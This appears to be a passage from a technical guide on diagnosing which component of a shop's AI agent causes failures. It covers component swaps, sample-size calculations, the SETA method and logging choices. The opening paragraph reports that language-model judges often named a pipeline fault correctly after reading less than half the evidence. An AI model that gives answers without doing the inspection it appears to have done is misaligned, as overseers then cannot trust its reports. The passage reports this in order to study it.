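Another risk is that language-model judges may recognise the kinds of fault that engineers like to inject. Judges find the planted errors in Who&When Pro far more often than natural ones. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) checked whether models had inspected the relevant evidence before naming an injected fault in a data pipeline. Seven commercial models named the right cause 48% of the time on average, but about 18% of their correct answers came after they had inspected less than half of the evidence path. If a judge forms the shop's candidate sets, the engineers should check which evidence it read as well as its answers.

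### Swapping in a perfect component

Failure shares describe what caused past failures. To learn how much a repair would help, engineers can replace a component with a perfect version and run the agent again. To test the planner, for example, a person could write the correct plan and query for each test request. Jarmak recommends such controlled changes but advises first ruling out the grader and the test environment as causes of failure. If the grader wrongly fails 2% of correct runs, perfect components can't remove those failures.

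As in a replay, perfect retrieval should return the best page for the query it receives. Otherwise, the measured gain from retrieval would include gains that belong to the planner.

Testing both replacements separately and together gives a two-by-two design. Suppose the shop gets these failure rates.

| | Current retrieval | Perfect retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Current planner | 20% | 14% |
| Perfect planner | 12% | 5% |

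A perfect planner lowers the failure rate by 8 percentage points, and perfect retrieval lowers it by 6. Together they lower it by 15, one more than the sum. That extra point is 10 more successes per 1,000 runs, and it appears only when the engineers make both changes.

The extra point is a net figure. Some runs contain two faults that are each enough to cause failure, so they succeed only after both repairs. Others would succeed after either repair, perhaps because a more specific query makes up for weak ranking. If 30 runs need both repairs and 20 would succeed after either, making both repairs prevents 80 + 60 − 20 + 30 = 150 failures.

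Independent faults would also produce a small surplus. If the three components failed independently, about 6 runs in 1,000 would contain both a planner and a retrieval fault by coincidence, so the other three rates in the table would imply a failure rate of 5.4% with both replacements. The observed 5% is barely different, so it is not evidence that the planner and retrieval interact.

These gains can differ from the failure shares. By the injection estimate, retrieval caused 75 of the 200 failures, but perfect retrieval prevents only 60 failures in 1,000 runs. Some of the other runs may still have failed because of another fault, although a difference this small could also be chance. The gains are also upper limits, since no real repair will make the planner perfect.

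### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the engineers want to know whether a new planner lowers the failure rate from 20% to 15%. With n runs of each version, the usual formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 900

The first number sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the second gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The shop would need about 1,800 runs in total. The difference between 20% and 12% is easier to detect and takes about 330 runs of each version. Confirming the one-point surplus in the two-by-two design would take about 34,000 runs in each of the four cells, so most teams should not try to interpret a surplus that small.

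Running both versions on the same tasks can save a lot of work, because tasks that both versions solve or both fail don't obscure the difference. The saving depends on how many outcomes differ between the versions.

| Tasks the new planner fixes | Tasks it breaks | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2% | 280 |
| 10% | 5% | 470 |
| 17% | 12% | 910 |

Every row has the same net improvement of five points. In the last row, the two versions' results on a task are unrelated, as they would be if luck alone decided each run, so pairing doesn't help. Repeating each task several times reduces the effect of luck, but ten runs of one request provide less information than ten different requests. He and colleagues therefore calculated some of their margins of error by resampling whole groups of related runs instead of single runs.

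### Checking each component in place

Engineers can also test components while the whole agent runs, without replacing any of them. *SETA* does this with rules about how a component's output should respond to a changed input. Adding fog to a photograph of a railway signal, for example, should not change how a classifier labels the signal. The method runs the system on the original and altered inputs and records which components break their rules. A component's *failure-contribution score* is the fraction of failed tests in which it broke a rule. The method then divides the scores by their total so that they add up to 1.

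The main test used a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, with one object detector and five classifiers that read particular signs and signals. The researchers altered railway images with simulated weather, blur and noise. The detector had the highest score for all ten kinds of alteration with published results. Its scores ranged from 0.07 for one type of noise to 0.50 for changes in brightness. Only two of the five classifiers ran, so the test provides no evidence about the other three. The published scores are supposed to be the divided ones, but their sums range from 0.10 to 1.05.

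A separate check estimated the accuracy of each of three image classifiers to within two percentage points, which was not precise enough to rank them. The paper names its custom network as the worst, but in its own figures another network was slightly less accurate, at 79.84% against 80.00%.

The method counts the system as failed whenever any component breaks a rule, even if the final result is fine. It can also attribute an earlier component's error to a later one. If fog makes the detector miss a speed sign, the sign classifier never runs, and the published procedure counts that as a classifier failure.

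The same thing could happen in the shop. Suppose that in 50 of 100 failed tests, rewording the customer's message makes the planner drop the sale from its query. In 40 of those, retrieval then returns a different page, which breaks retrieval's own rule. In the other 50 tests, retrieval alone is at fault. The planner's score is 0.5 and retrieval's is 0.9. Dividing each by their sum gives 36% and 64%, although each component started half of the failures.

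*SETA* describes its scores as correlational, not causal. Engineers can make the scores more useful by judging each component against the input it actually received. These checks can also run on live traffic, where they would rule out components as the cause of a failure before anyone investigates it.

### Choosing what to log

The easiest way to separate two components is often to record what passes between them. If the planner and retrieval always appear together, the log fails the rank test, and logging more failures will not separate their shares. Records of what passes between components would help the shop most.

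| What to log | What it helps to distinguish |
|---|---|
| The customer's request and the search query | A planner fault from a retrieval fault |
| The text of each page as retrieved | A badly ranked page from one that the shop edited later |
| The arguments and results of tool calls | A tool-call fault from the other two |
| The refunds that the monitor blocked | Frequent upstream faults from a weak monitor |

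Chen and colleagues captured records like the first three without modifying their agents, by placing software between the agents and the language model. The shop could also have ordinary code reread the order after every change, so the evidence doesn't depend on whether the model checks.

If full logging costs too much or stores too much personal data, the shop can use it for a random 20% of runs, chosen before each run starts. In 1,000 runs, about 40 failures would then have full records. Engineers could diagnose each failure first from the default fields alone and then from the full record. Comparing the two diagnoses would measure masking on natural faults, which injection can only imitate. Those 40 failures alone would give an estimate of the planner's share with a margin of about ±15 points, and they would help show whether the injected faults were realistic.

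### Reporting shares as ranges

A single figure of 37.5% for the planner doesn't show the uncertainty from sampling error or from the possibility that natural faults appear differently in the logs than injected ones. In the experiment, a retrieval fault was twice as likely as a planner fault to appear as {P,R}. With 150 faults of each kind, sampling error alone could put that ratio anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.7. Engineers who doubt that their injected faults were realistic might consider any ratio from 1 to 4 plausible.

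| Component | Best estimate | If the ratio is between 1 and 4 | With sampling error in the field log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 37.5% | 30–50% | 22–60% |
| Retrieval | 37.5% | 25–45% | 16–53% |
| Tool call | 25% | 25% | 18–32% |

More field failures would reduce only the extra width in the last column. If the two ranges are reported separately, a manager can decide whether to pay for more data or for better logs.

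From these figures, the shop can't tell whether the planner or retrieval causes more failures. The swaps suggest it's the planner, but distinguishing a 12% failure rate from a 14% one would take about 4,400 runs of each version. If the shop can't afford that many, it could reasonably start with whichever component is cheaper to repair.
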